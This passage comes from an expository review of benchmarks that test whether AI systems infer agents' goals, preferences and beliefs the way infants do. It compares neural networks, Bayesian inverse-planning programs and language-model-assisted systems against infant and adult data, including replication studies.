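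Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these networks had learned about preferences in training but couldn't handle the longer test videos. Stojnić and colleagues later reported that one of the two, a network that predicts movements, had made errors about ten times as large on the training task about preferences as a simpler network of the same kind. That network may never have learned about preferences properly.

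The simpler related model made a different mistake, predicting that agents would prefer places to objects even though the training episodes contain evidence against that rule. It scored 26.3 percent, far below chance. In about three pairs out of four, its surprise score was higher when the agent went to its favourite object in a new place.

Both transformers score much higher, at 82.1 and 73.7 percent. Li and colleagues credit the attention mechanism, which lets a network relate separate items in a scene directly. The pixel-only transformer also had more varied training than the earlier networks, so its score does not show how much the design contributed.

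However, neither transformer scores above chance on the test of whether a preference belongs to a specific agent. A network would produce this combination of scores if it learned from the familiarization which object the agent prefers and then applied that preference to any agent. The first three networks also score about 50 percent on this test, but the likely reason is that they had learned no preference to apply.

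#### IRENE's unusual result

IRENE has the opposite pattern, scoring 74.9 percent on the test of whose preference it is and only 48.5 percent on the test of an agent's favourite object. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can link preferences to specific agents, but a network would seem to need to learn what an agent prefers before it could do that.

One possible explanation is that, during familiarization, the agent's preferred object stays in roughly the same place in one test but moves all over the grid in the other. IRENE may therefore learn a preference only when location doesn't predict where the agent will go.

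Bortoletto and colleagues' experiments with altered versions of IRENE are evidence against this. One version used only the links between neighbouring items, which often left the agent unconnected to anything. It scored 98.2 percent on the test of whose preference it is and 99.7 percent on telling efficient agents from inefficient ones, but it was at chance on the test of an agent's favourite object and scored only 31.7 percent on a test of the shortest route, which every other network nearly solves. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on the two tests that compare agents while predicting their behaviour very badly. Bortoletto and colleagues do not establish what the altered version responds to instead, and until somebody does, IRENE's 74.9 percent is weak evidence that it understands individual preferences.

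#### Barriers without preferences

The scores confirm that a network can do well on the blocked-goal test without identifying which object the agent prefers. Three of the four networks that score at or below chance on the favourite-object test (the original video network, the original sequence network and IRENE) score between about 72 and 86 percent on the blocked-goal test, as does the network that prefers places.

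Stojnić and colleagues say the video network may have succeeded by learning that barriers block objects and that agents move to objects, which is enough to pass.

#### Straight to the goal

Networks that have learned to find the shortest route are nearly perfect on the two basic efficiency tests. This is a real achievement, and infants' results are also clearest on these tests. But finding the shortest route also gives the networks misleadingly high scores on the key and barrier tests.

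The first three networks average between 67 and 80 percent on that task. They would have scored about 83 percent by always predicting that the agent goes straight to the object. Their accuracy is nearly 100 percent when there is no barrier, but only 47 to 63 percent when the barrier blocks the object and the agent needs the key.

Bortoletto and colleagues retrained IRENE on different combinations of the four training tasks. After training on all four, it averaged 71.5 percent on the key-and-barrier test. After training only on agents that walk to a single object, without any training on keys, it averaged about 87 percent, 15.8 points higher. Training on keys improved IRENE's performance where the key matters, but lowered its average by causing mistakes in the two easier versions, where ignoring the key is correct.

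The pixel-only transformer scored 21.4 percent with the blocking barrier, far below chance. Li and colleagues looked at the frames it predicted and found that the green wall faded in them before the agent had reached the lock. They think the network had learned to associate the fading with elapsed time. In the training videos, the wall encloses both the agent and the key, so the trip is short. In the test, the agent has to travel farther, so the wall stays longer than the network predicts.

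### Comparing networks with infants

Stojnić and colleagues standardized infants' looking times and networks' prediction errors within each task so that the two could be compared. They then measured the distance between each network's average response to the unexpected endings and the infants' average. The distances for the three original networks were 0.297, 0.319 and 0.492. A hypothetical observer with no expectations would be closer to the infants than any of these networks, at 0.143.

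This result reflects the measure as much as the networks. Individual infants vary so much that their standardized averages probably lie close to zero on most tasks, so an observer without expectations will match them well. A network with firm and correct expectations could score poorly.

The same problem affects claims of a close match. Hein and Diepold report that their transformer resembles infants more closely than earlier networks, but warn that it tends to exploit quirks of the training data. Bortoletto and colleagues write that IRENE's results generally align with infants' on four tasks: the blocked goal, the efficient agent, the inefficient agent and the key. But infants showed a reliable response only on the efficient agent task. On the other three, IRENE's results match infant averages that could easily have come out the other way.

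Researchers also haven't settled what a network should expect from an inefficient agent. In 2021, Gandhi and colleagues criticized the networks for expecting efficiency even from agents that had behaved inefficiently. Two years later, Stojnić and colleagues, an overlapping team, criticized the same kinds of network for *not* expecting it. The two papers compare different pairs of videos, so both observations may be accurate. But they can't both be failures to match the same infant, and the infant data so far don't show which one is.

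### AGENT: one adult and one network

AGENT has no infant results of its own, but Shu and colleagues had adults rate its videos, and a single adult observer scored 91 percent. ToMnet-G, a network from the same general family as BIB's original three, scored 90 percent after training on all 13 types of trial. Like IRENE, it receives the scene as a graph. Its graph links the agent to every other item.

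ToMnet-G was less accurate on types of trial that were missing from its training. Its accuracy fell to 65 percent on the missing type when one type was held out, and to 71 percent when a whole scenario was held out. The adults had no training on any of the types.

These figures show that the differences between AGENT's training and test sets, which Gandhi and colleagues criticise as relatively minor, were enough to remove most of the network's advantage over guessing. The network did worse when one type was left out of training than when a whole scenario was left out. This may be because a network trained only on the neighbouring types can learn a shortcut that fails on the missing type.

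The evidence from AGENT is limited because it comes mostly from this one network. Bortoletto and colleagues wanted to test IRENE on AGENT too, but found no published code for the benchmark or its models. They tried to rebuild the method from the paper but gave up. As of 2024, they knew of no other paper that had used the benchmark.

### Infant concepts and current multimodal models

The networks above had to learn that agents have goals. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tests whether a network learns faster if it acquires such concepts first, as infants seem to. It uses sequences of simple pictures based on Woodward's experiment. An actor goes to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the network predicts where the actor will go next. Living actors, such as a girl, go to the same object as before,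 while lifeless ones, such as a suitcase, return to the same place.

Treger and Ullman trained two nearly identical networks, only one of which received the label "animate" or "inanimate" for each actor, with no information about what the labels meant. After 320 training examples, the network with labels reached perfect accuracy, while the other reached about 80 percent. On a longer version of the task with entirely new actors, the network with labels scored 100 percent and the other scored 65 percent.

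The label makes the problem much easier because it sorts the actors into the two groups that behave differently. A later experiment made a fairer comparison by giving both networks extra frames that showed whether the actor could move by itself. One network learned to classify actors as animate or inanimate before it learned to predict where they would go. That network was again nearly perfect, while the other's score rose from about 60 to 85 percent as its training set grew. Learning in stages clearly helped, but the researchers chose the first stage and supplied its correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a network or an infant would develop the concept of an animate thing unaided.

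Treger and Ullman also gave a video version of the test to 200 adults and eight multimodal models. In 100 of the videos, a person or animal walks to one of two objects. In the other 100, a swinging pendulum pushes something lifeless, such as a ball, towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. Each adult watched one video.

Treger and Ullman report accuracy, counting "same object" as correct for living actors and "same place" as correct for lifeless ones. A viewer who always chose the same object would score 100 percent on videos with living actors and zero on the rest. To make such habits easier to see, the table converts their scores into the percentage of videos for which each viewer chose the same object.

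| | Living actor | Lifeless actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 19 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 12 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 6 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 51 | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 53 | −12 |

With 100 videos of each kind, a difference of up to about 14 points could be due to chance. The newer or stronger model from each of the four developers therefore distinguishes living from lifeless actors, and the other four models do not. Most of the models fell significantly short of people on living actors, as Treger and Ullman emphasize, but Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2 scored somewhat above the adults. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

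Claude Opus 4.6's results show why the test needs both halves. Its 94 percent accuracy on lifeless actors was significantly better than the adults', but it also predicted that most of the people and animals would return to the same place. Much of its success on the lifeless half came from a general bias toward places, a mistake one of the original BIB networks also made. GPT-5.2 tended toward the opposite error, predicting in 42 percent of cases that pushed objects would follow their earlier target.

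This test is easier than BIB in one important respect, because its actors are recognizable. A model trained on text about girls and cakes could predict that a girl will want the cake without using what she did in the video, which isn't possible with BIB's coloured shapes. The scenes also contain no barriers, keys or second agents, so these scores are relevant only to BIB's first task, the favourite object.

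## How inverse planning solves the agent tests

Inverse planning assumes from the start that agents have goals, whereas trained networks have to learn this from examples. An ordinary planner takes an agent's goals and the layout of a scene and works out what the agent should do. Inverse planning takes what the agent did and works out which goals and costs would have made that a sensible plan. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described how people understand one another's actions in these terms. Researchers have since built two inverse planning programs for the infant-style benchmarks, one for AGENT and one for BIB, and both do well on tests that the networks fail. Both programs also have a great deal of knowledge built in, so it is less clear what their scores show.

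### From an action to a preference

An inverse-planning program works in five steps:

1. It proposes a hypothesis about the agent, such as how much the agent values each object and how costly it finds each kind of movement.
2. It plans with those values in a simulated copy of the scene.
3. It compares the plan with what the agent did.
4. It repeats this for other hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the ones that fit best.
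5. It predicts the test video using the updated probabilities. The further the agent departs from the prediction, the more surprising the video.

Suppose an agent might value object A at 10 and object B at 4, or the reverse, and the program starts with even odds. Getting over a wall costs 6. The agent is more likely to cross the wall the more the reward *R* exceeds the cost *C*, according to the logistic function:

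$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R-C)}}$$

In one familiarization video, the agent crosses the wall to reach A. In another, it refuses to cross the same wall to reach B. The table shows the probability of these events under each hypothesis.

| | A worth 10, B worth 4 | A worth 4, B worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses for A | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| Agent refuses for B | 0.881 | 0.018 |
| Both events | 0.865 | 0.002 |

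Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability it gave to the events, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.865}{0.5 \times 0.865 + 0.5 \times 0.002} \approx 0.998$$

The program now assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent preferring A. The refusal is stronger evidence than the crossing, because an agent that valued B at 10 would hardly ever turn back at a wall when crossing it subtracts 6 from that value. By itself, the refusal would have raised the probability to 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the crossing.

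In the test video, both objects are present and there is no wall. Applying the logistic function to the difference in value between the objects, the agent chooses B with probability 0.0025 if it prefers A and 0.9975 if it prefers B. Weighting these by the updated probabilities gives

$$P(B) \approx 0.9975 \times 0.0025 + 0.0025 \times 0.9975 \approx 0.005$$

So the program assigns a probability of about 1 in 200 to the agent choosing B. A common measure of surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 5.3 for B and 0.005 for A. Without the familiarization videos, the surprise would have been 0.69 for either object.

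The program has learned more than a rule that the agent always goes to A. If the test put the wall in front of A only, A would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the agent, the same as B, so the program would expect either choice about equally. The rule would wrongly predict A.

### BIPaCK on AGENT

Shu and colleagues built a program called BIPaCK, short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge, to take the AGENT tests. The logistic rule in the example is not BIPaCK's own likelihood. BIPaCK compares whole paths, starting with the best path under a given hypothesis:

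$$\hat{\Gamma} = G(S^0,\Phi,\Theta) = \arg\max_{\Gamma}\left[R(\Gamma) - \sum_{i=1}^{T} C_i\right]$$

Γ is a path of *T* steps, and $S^0$ is the starting layout. Φ stands for physical settings such as gravity and friction, and Θ for the agent's rewards and costs. $R(\Gamma)$ is the reward for the object where the path ends, or 0 if it doesn't end at an object. $C_i$ is the cost of step *i*, which depends on the force needed to move the agent. The plan is the path with the greatest reward minus the total cost of its steps.

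BIPaCK then judges a hypothesis by the distance *D* between the planned path and the real one:

$$P(\Gamma \mid S^0,\Phi,\Theta) = e^{-\beta D(\Gamma,\hat{\Gamma})}, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

A path that matches the plan exactly gets a value of 1, a path at a distance of 5 gets about 0.37, and a path at a distance of 10 gets about 0.14. BIPaCK uses these values to update its hypotheses, first on the training videos and then on the familiarization videos of each trial. The printed formula for this update adds the values for separate videos, whereas Bayes' rule would multiply them. The difference doesn't affect familiarization in three of AGENT's four scenarios, because they have only one familiarization video. In the worked example, adding the values would have given 0.93 instead of 0.998.

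The surprise score is the average distance between the agent's path in the test video and the paths that BIPaCK predicts, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis:

$$\text{surprise} = \mathbb{E}_{P(\Phi,\Theta \mid X_{\text{fam}},X_{\text{train}})}\left[D\left(\Gamma_{\text{test}},\,G(S^0_{\text{test}},\Phi,\Theta)\right)\right]$$

$X_{\text{train}}$ and $X_{\text{fam}}$ are the training and familiarization videos.

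In the main experiments, BIPaCK receives the position, size and colour of every item from the benchmark's records, so it does not have to interpret any images. It rebuilds the scene roughly in a physics simulator, with blocks for obstacles and balls for everything else. For the scenario with hidden obstacles, Shu and colleagues removed the screen from the data and filled in the missing part of the agent's path with a smooth curve. BIPaCK can then check whether the path makes sense in the revealed scene, apparently without first having to guess what the screen is hiding.

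The table shows accuracy in percent. "One adult" is the estimated accuracy of a single human observer. The average rating of ten observers ordered every pair correctly.

| Scenario | One adult | BIPaCK, trained on all types | BIPaCK, one type held out | BIPaCK, one scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 95 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Action efficiency | 91 | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Hidden obstacles | 92 | 90 | 86 | 87 |
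| Costs and rewards | 87 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| All | 91 | 96 | 94 | 94 |

Leaving a trial type or a whole scenario out of training hardly affects BIPaCK, but it sharply lowered the accuracy of the trained network ToMnet-G. BIPaCK has less to learn because it uses the training videos only to set quantities such as the cost of a movement. On the two types of preference trial that a system cannot pass without using the agent's earlier choice, BIPaCK scored 97 and 100 percent, while ToMnet-G scored 57 and 67 percent, even though both had trained on them.

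BIPaCK's accuracy dropped most on the trials that replace a wall with a lower one, from 85 percent with full training to 75 percent when Shu and colleagues held out the whole scenario. Its estimates of the effort each action takes were off, so it sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall instead of jumping over it. The familiarization video partly corrected such mistakes, and accuracy would have been another 10 to 15 points lower without it.

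### The hierarchical Bayesian model on BIB

Gandhi and colleagues thought that BIPaCK's approach would not be straightforward to extend to BIB, because it needed features that BIB did not provide. A year later, *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* presented HBToM, a program that gets the information it needs from BIB's data files.

HBToM is hierarchical because it estimates two lasting traits for each agent, preference and efficiency, and uses them to predict what the agent will do in a particular trial. It begins by assuming that an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two objects. If the agent then goes to the same object in all eight familiarization trials, the probability that it will do so again is

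$$\frac{8+1}{8+2} = 0.9$$

HBToM keeps separate estimates for each agent, so its estimate for a new agent starts at 50 percent. BIB's new-agent test requires this lack of expectation, which most of the trained networks failed to show.

Efficiency is a number β that controls how reliably the agent takes the best available step. The probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

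where *Q* is minus the total cost of reaching the goal if the agent starts with that action. If one step leads to a route that costs 2 units more than another, an agent with β = 0.8 is about five times as likely to take the cheaper one. For an agent with β = 0.2, the ratio is only about 1.5. An agent that makes needless detours during familiarization gets a low β, and HBToM is then less surprised by further detours. The logistic rule in the worked example is the same formula with two options and β = 1.

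To judge a test video, HBToM measures how much its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency change during the video, and how improbable the movements are overall. It converts each measure into a plausibility rating and multiplies the ratings, so one very low rating is enough to mark the video as unexpected.

HBToM's scores on BIB range from 94.9 to 99.7 percent. It scored 99.2 percent on the task that tests whether a model ties a preference to a particular agent. It scored 99.7 percent on both the favourite-object task and the task where a barrier blocks the object and the agent needs the key. BIB's original networks did little better than chance on the barrier task. HBToM's lowest score was on the basic shortest-route test, which those networks nearly solved. HBToM rounds BIB's smooth movements to squares on a grid, and the lost precision may explain the errors.

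These scores show that HBToM matches BIB's answer key, but the 11-month-olds matched that key on only two of six tasks, so the scores don't show that HBToM responds as infants do.

### How much the programs know in advance

Li and colleagues object that BIPaCK and HBToM do well on "synthetic benchmarks built with similar priors as the models" and may do poorly in real scenes. The objection is partly about input, since both programs receive a list of objects and positions, whereas a person sees a picture. But the neural networks ToMnet-G and IRENE received the same kind of list, on AGENT and BIB respectively. ToMnet-G came fairly close to BIPaCK on types of trial it had trained on but fell far behind on new ones, and IRENE scored well below HBToM on most of BIB's tests. The list may be necessary for the programs' high scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between them and the networks.

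The built-in assumptions explain more of the models' success. BIPaCK and HBToM both assume that agents pursue objects, so neither can mistakenly infer that an agent prefers a place, the error that Woodward's experiment and BIB's first task were designed to detect. BIB's blocked-goal task tests whether a system rules out enclosed objects as goals. HBToM has a rule that does this, so its success on the task shows only that its designers wrote the rule correctly.

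HBToM's designers also tuned its scoring with examples that the trained networks did not have. BIB's training set contains no unexpected endings, so the designers generated 220 episodes similar to the test episodes, with both plausible and implausible endings, and used them to tune two of the three plausibility ratings. They set the third by hand.

The case against BIPaCK is weaker. Shu and colleagues gave each animated agent random preferences and generated its path with handwritten rules for getting past each kind of obstacle. BIPaCK uses a general planner and a different physics simulator, so it doesn't simply run the video generator in reverse. Its errors on the lower wall show that the results of the two programs can differ. But the videos and BIPaCK are still built on the same assumption, that an agent values objects and takes a sensible route to them.

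Shu and colleagues reply that the tests show models need this kind of structure, whether learned or built in. BIB's rules also allow built-in knowledge.

The results partly support this reply. One small set of assumptions about preferences, effort and barriers produces nearly every expected answer in BIB, so the tasks fit together as tests of a single theory of action. The trained networks' failures suggest that these benchmarks' training videos alone don't teach that theory. But the failures of a few fairly small networks don't show that a system needs an explicit planner, let alone one written by hand. A larger network might learn from other material to weigh rewards against effort.

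HBToM's designers acknowledge that writing the structure by hand also gets harder as scenes become more realistic. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Beliefs and desires are explicit in an inverse-planning program, so a researcher can change one and see the effect. However, someone has to specify how the world works, what agents value and how they choose, and the program can do badly when real behaviour doesn't fit those assumptions.

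### Language models that describe the agent

Since 2025, researchers have used language models to do much of this specification. They have tested the resulting systems on written stories, mazes and household tasks rather than on BIB or AGENT, so the scores don't show how well the systems would do on infant-style videos.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called LIRAS. A multimodal language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a description of the scene and writes a short program that defines the objects, the possible actions and what the agent might want or believe. It then examines the picture one square at a time to find where everything is. A separate inverse-planning program uses this information to infer what the agent wants or believes from its actions.

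One of their tests closely resembles AGENT's scenario on costs and rewards. An astronaut crosses several kinds of terrain and may pick up packages on the way, and the viewer judges how hard each terrain is for the astronaut to cross and how much the astronaut values each package. The table shows the correlation between each system's answers and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The ablated version of LIRAS writes the same kind of program but has the language model answer directly, without inverse planning.

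| | Value of packages | Cost of terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| LIRAS, ablated | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| LIRAS | 0.87 | 0.75 |

In the ablated version, this language model had a correct description of the scene but could not draw the right conclusions from it. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger reasoning model, needed no planner to judge terrain costs about as well as LIRAS. It also roughly matched LIRAS on most of the five sets of key-and-door mazes that Ying and colleagues tried. Language models have improved greatly since then, so LIRAS's advantage may have shrunk.

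LIRAS still needs someone to state the rules of the scene, including that agents cannot walk through buildings. The language model turns this rule into code, but the system doesn't infer that buildings are solid.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated the choice of what to represent. The system starts with a minimal description of a character's mind and adds goals, beliefs or earlier events only if they make the answer more certain. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without the florist knowing, and the florist starts arranging them. The system first leaves out what the florist does and gives a probability of 0.50 that the florist thinks the roses are fresh. It then adds the florist's actions and goal, which provide evidence about that belief.

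Across five benchmarks of questions about characters' minds, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent. GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4 percent when asked the questions directly. With descriptions the researchers specified by hand, the system averaged 82.7 percent, so automating this step lowered the average by less than two points. AutoToM also uses the language model to estimate how likely a character with a given goal and belief is to take a certain action. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model for the same purpose. This removes the need to write a planner, but Zhang and colleagues found that the estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

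*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the language model. The model lists what two people could have done and rates each option for how well it meets their goal, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A fixed formula then adds a penalty for discomfort, which is smaller in more intimate relationships. For example, if two people bite from the same burrito, the program infers a stronger desire for the food if their relationship is formal than if they are close, because only a strong desire would outweigh the awkwardness.

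In six experiments with 1,554 people, the program's predictions correlated with average human judgments at about 0.99. That figure makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers averaged over many scenarios and fitted its settings to people's answers, although they always tested it on scenarios left out of the fitting. The stronger evidence is that settings fitted only to stories about sharing food also predicted judgments about matters such as sharing a bed or revealing a salary, with a correlation of 0.98. The language model made the program usable in everyday situations, but the researchers still chose desire, effort and discomfort as the factors that mattered.

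*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that agents plan. Its system, ROTE, has a language model write many short Python programs, such as "patrol the grid clockwise", that could have produced the observed behaviour, then weighs them using Bayes' rule. In a grid world, ROTE predicted people's next moves more accurately than AutoToM and about as accurately as human observers.

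This result suggests that a system can predict some behaviour well without working out rewards and costs. But the test suited ROTE, because the people whose behaviour it predicted were acting out ten routines that the researchers had designed as simple programs. ROTE beat the human observers on repetitive routines such as moving in an L-shape, but they did much better than ROTE when the person had a goal to reach, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

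## Tests of belief, helping and the difference between agents and objects

BIB and AGENT leave out much of what people notice about one another, including false beliefs and whether agents help or obstruct each other. In 2024, Li and colleagues, who ran the pixel-only transformer on BIB, published eight more tasks to fill some of these gaps. The tasks use BIB's format, and each has 1,000 episodes.

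### Eight tasks in four pairs

One pair of tasks tests whether a system attributes goals only to things that move by themselves. In the familiarization trials, a shape always travels to the same one of two objects. In the agent version, it sets off on its own. In the object version, it stays still until a rotating spinner hits it. The two objects then swap places, and a grey square covers the shape's starting point, so the viewer has to remember what made it move in the earlier trials. An agent should go to the same object in its new place. A shape that moves only when hit has no preference, so the benchmark counts the old place as its expected destination. In Woodward's reaching study, infants expected a hand to keep reaching for the same object, but did not expect this of a mechanical claw.

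Another pair of tests concerns affiliation. During familiarization, a shape approaches one of two others, to show that they belong together. In the test, the two others each make a distinctive movement, and the first shape then copies one of them. A viewer should expect it to copy its companion. A second version adds an object that the shape could reach by making the same movement, so it might be moving to reach the object rather than to imitate. A viewer should then expect copying less strongly. Li and colleagues still had to count one ending as unexpected under this format, and they chose the one where the shape moves like its companion. A viewer who reasonably had no expectation either way would score 50 percent on this version.

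The helping and hindering tasks begin with an agent heading for an object while two other agents watch. In the helping task, a barrier blocks the way and one onlooker removes it. In the hindering task, one onlooker moves a barrier into the agent's path. The other onlooker does nothing in both tasks. In the test, the object and the barriers are gone, and the agent approaches one of the onlookers. It should approach the helper rather than the bystander, and the bystander rather than the hinderer.

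In the belief tasks, an agent looks for an object in one of two rooms. Grey screens sometimes block its view, but during familiarization the object is always in the same room and the agent always goes there. In the test, a second agent moves the object to the other room. In the true-belief task, the first agent sees this happen. In the false-belief task, it arrives afterwards, so it should look in the original room.

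Li and colleagues designed twelve new background tasks to prepare their transformer for these tests. The table shows the transformer's pairwise accuracy in percent. With 1,000 pairs, guessing would usually score within three points of 50.

| Task | Expected ending | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-moving shape | goes to the same object | 40.8 |
| Pushed shape | goes to the same place | 53.5 |
| Affiliation | copies its companion | 38.6 |
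| Affiliation, with an object to reach | does not copy its companion | 50.2 |
| Helping | approaches the helper | 60.7 |
| Hindering | approaches the bystander | 58.3 |
| True belief | looks in the new room | 97.5 |
| False belief | looks in the old room | 2.4 |

The network showed no sign of distinguishing agents from objects. It scored well below chance with the self-moving shape, although it scored 73.7 percent on BIB's similar test of a favourite object. Whatever it had learned about preferences did not transfer to a fairly similar scene. It also scored below chance on the basic affiliation task, and Li and colleagues explain neither result.

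The scores for helping and hindering are low but more encouraging than they look, because neither of two simple rules would score above chance on both tasks. If the network had always predicted that the agent would approach the onlooker who moved the barrier, it would have passed the helping task and failed the hindering task. Always predicting that the agent would approach the bystander would have done the reverse.

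The network was also at a disadvantage on these two tasks because it saw only one familiarization trial. In some of those trials, the agent reaches its object with no barrier in the way, so it is impossible to tell who helped. Li and colleagues also describe a hindering episode in which the network chose the right onlooker but drew the agent arriving from the wrong direction. This was probably because agents in the hindering videos used for training always started near the top of the grid. Since the score depends on pixel errors, a mistake about the agent's path can outweigh a correct prediction of whom it will approach.

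All of this evidence comes from one network. Most of the other models that researchers had tried on BIB follow a single agent, so they would need changes before they could take these tests.

### Where the object is and what the agent saw

The transformer scored 2.4 percent on the false-belief task, so far below chance that it must have made strong but wrong predictions. In nearly 98 percent of pairs, its surprise score was lower when the agent went straight to a room where the agent had no reason to look.

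The true-belief score shows what the expectation was. The table compares three rules that all fit the familiarization trials.

| Rule | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to the room it has always gone to | wrong | right |
| The agent goes to the room where the object is | right | wrong |
| The agent goes to the room where it last saw the object | right | right |

The transformer's scores match the second rule almost perfectly. It tracked the object and predicted that the agent would go there, regardless of what the agent had seen. If it had been tested only on the true-belief task, its result would have looked excellent. The false-belief task alone would be just as misleading, because a network could pass it without representing a belief, by predicting that the agent would repeat its usual trip.

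The test video itself shows the second agent moving the object while the first is away, so having only one familiarization trial does not explain this failure. Li and colleagues suggest that the network may fail because it does not represent beliefs at all, or because it does not account for the fact that a screen can block an agent's view.

If the screens did not block its view, the agent would see the object in its new place on arrival and would be right to go there. An observer who understood belief would then give the same answers as the transformer. Viewers of a flat grid could plausibly assume that the agent can see past the screens, and the infants who watched BIB may have assumed the same about its barriers. Testing whether the transformer expects an agent to notice an object behind a screen would help show whether it makes this assumption or fails to understand belief.

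### How secure the infant findings are

The expected answers for the eight tasks come from earlier experiments, as they do in BIB. Li and colleagues did not test infants on the tasks themselves, and some of the earlier findings now look less secure. The expected answer for the second affiliation task is based partly on unpublished research.

#### Helpers and hinderers

In the best-known study of helping, published by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues in 2007, infants watched a character struggle to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up and a third pushed it down. Most infants later reached for the helper. The ManyBabies Consortium, a network of infant laboratories, repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, and found evidence against a preference for the helper in this set-up.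 They conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later or does not exist.

McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), who are members of the consortium, write in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that they could not easily tell whether the problem in the hill replication lay with the phenomenon, the hill scene or something else, such as the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. Other methods have also produced evidence that infants prefer helpers. In a study that Li and colleagues cite, two puppets each opened a door for a third puppet. Ten-month-olds more often reached for the puppet whose door led to the object that the third puppet preferred. The hill replication doesn't directly test that result.

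Even if infants do firmly prefer helpers, the infant studies and the benchmark measure different things. An infant who reaches for a helper shows its own preference. The benchmark tests whether the viewer expects an agent to approach whoever helped it, which requires the viewer to attribute a social preference to someone else.

#### False beliefs

From about the age of four, children can usually explain in words that somebody has a false belief. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported an earlier form of this understanding in 15-month-olds, who seemed to expect a person to search where she had last seen a toy, even after it had moved without her knowledge. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds looked in advance towards the place where a person with a false belief would search.

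Attempts to replicate the 2007 study have mostly failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, did not find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds, or in a further test of 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, followed the original procedure as closely as they could, with two of the original researchers on the team. Only about half of their 160 toddlers looked towards the place where the person was about to act. If toddlers don't anticipate the action at all, researchers cannot use their looks to tell what they think the person believes, so the failure is evidence against the test more than against the toddlers' abilities.

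ManyBabies researchers designed new videos to avoid this problem, and 47 laboratories took part. Zimmer (2025) gives the full design in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. One animated figure chases another through an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. The chased figure hides in one box and the chaser follows. In pilot tests, about 68 percent of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit before the chaser came out, so the videos do make toddlers anticipate where the chaser will go.

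In the main test, the chased figure hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all of this or is away while it happens. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds while the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at. A viewer who keeps track of what the chaser knows should look more at the correct exit when the chaser has seen the move.

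*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The adults clearly distinguished a chaser that knew where to go from one that did not. The toddlers did not make this distinction.

The experiment tested whether toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance, not whether they understand false beliefs. The absent chaser never saw the other figure enter either box, so it had no belief, true or false, about which box was right. Many psychologists think that telling knowledge from ignorance is easier and develops first, so the toddlers' negative result looks worse for claims about false belief. But the researchers had warned beforehand against reading too much into a negative result. They had chosen a scene with several steps so they could later turn it into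 a false-belief test, and a simpler scene might have given a positive result.

Newer evidence also supports early belief understanding. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 118 toddlers aged 15 months in three experiments. A character wanted one of two toys, each in its own box, and somebody switched the toys while the character was away. When the character returned, two onlookers each opened a box. If the onlookers had missed the switch, the well-meaning one opened the wrong box, but toddlers still preferred that onlooker. To do this, they had to take account of what the onlookers had seen. The study measured preferences between agents rather than anticipatory looks, so it may have detected an ability that eye-tracking missed.

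The transformer's 2.4 percent is a clear failure by adult standards, since adults expect people to search where they last saw something. Whether infants expect this too is still an open question. Some earlier replications found that toddlers anticipated correctly in true-belief scenes and looked at chance in false-belief scenes. Zimmer points out that toddlers could produce this pattern just by telling knowledge from ignorance. Even so, the transformer differed from those toddlers, because it kept its original expectation at full strength when the agent had missed the switch, instead of falling to chance.

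### Questions about beliefs, in video and in words

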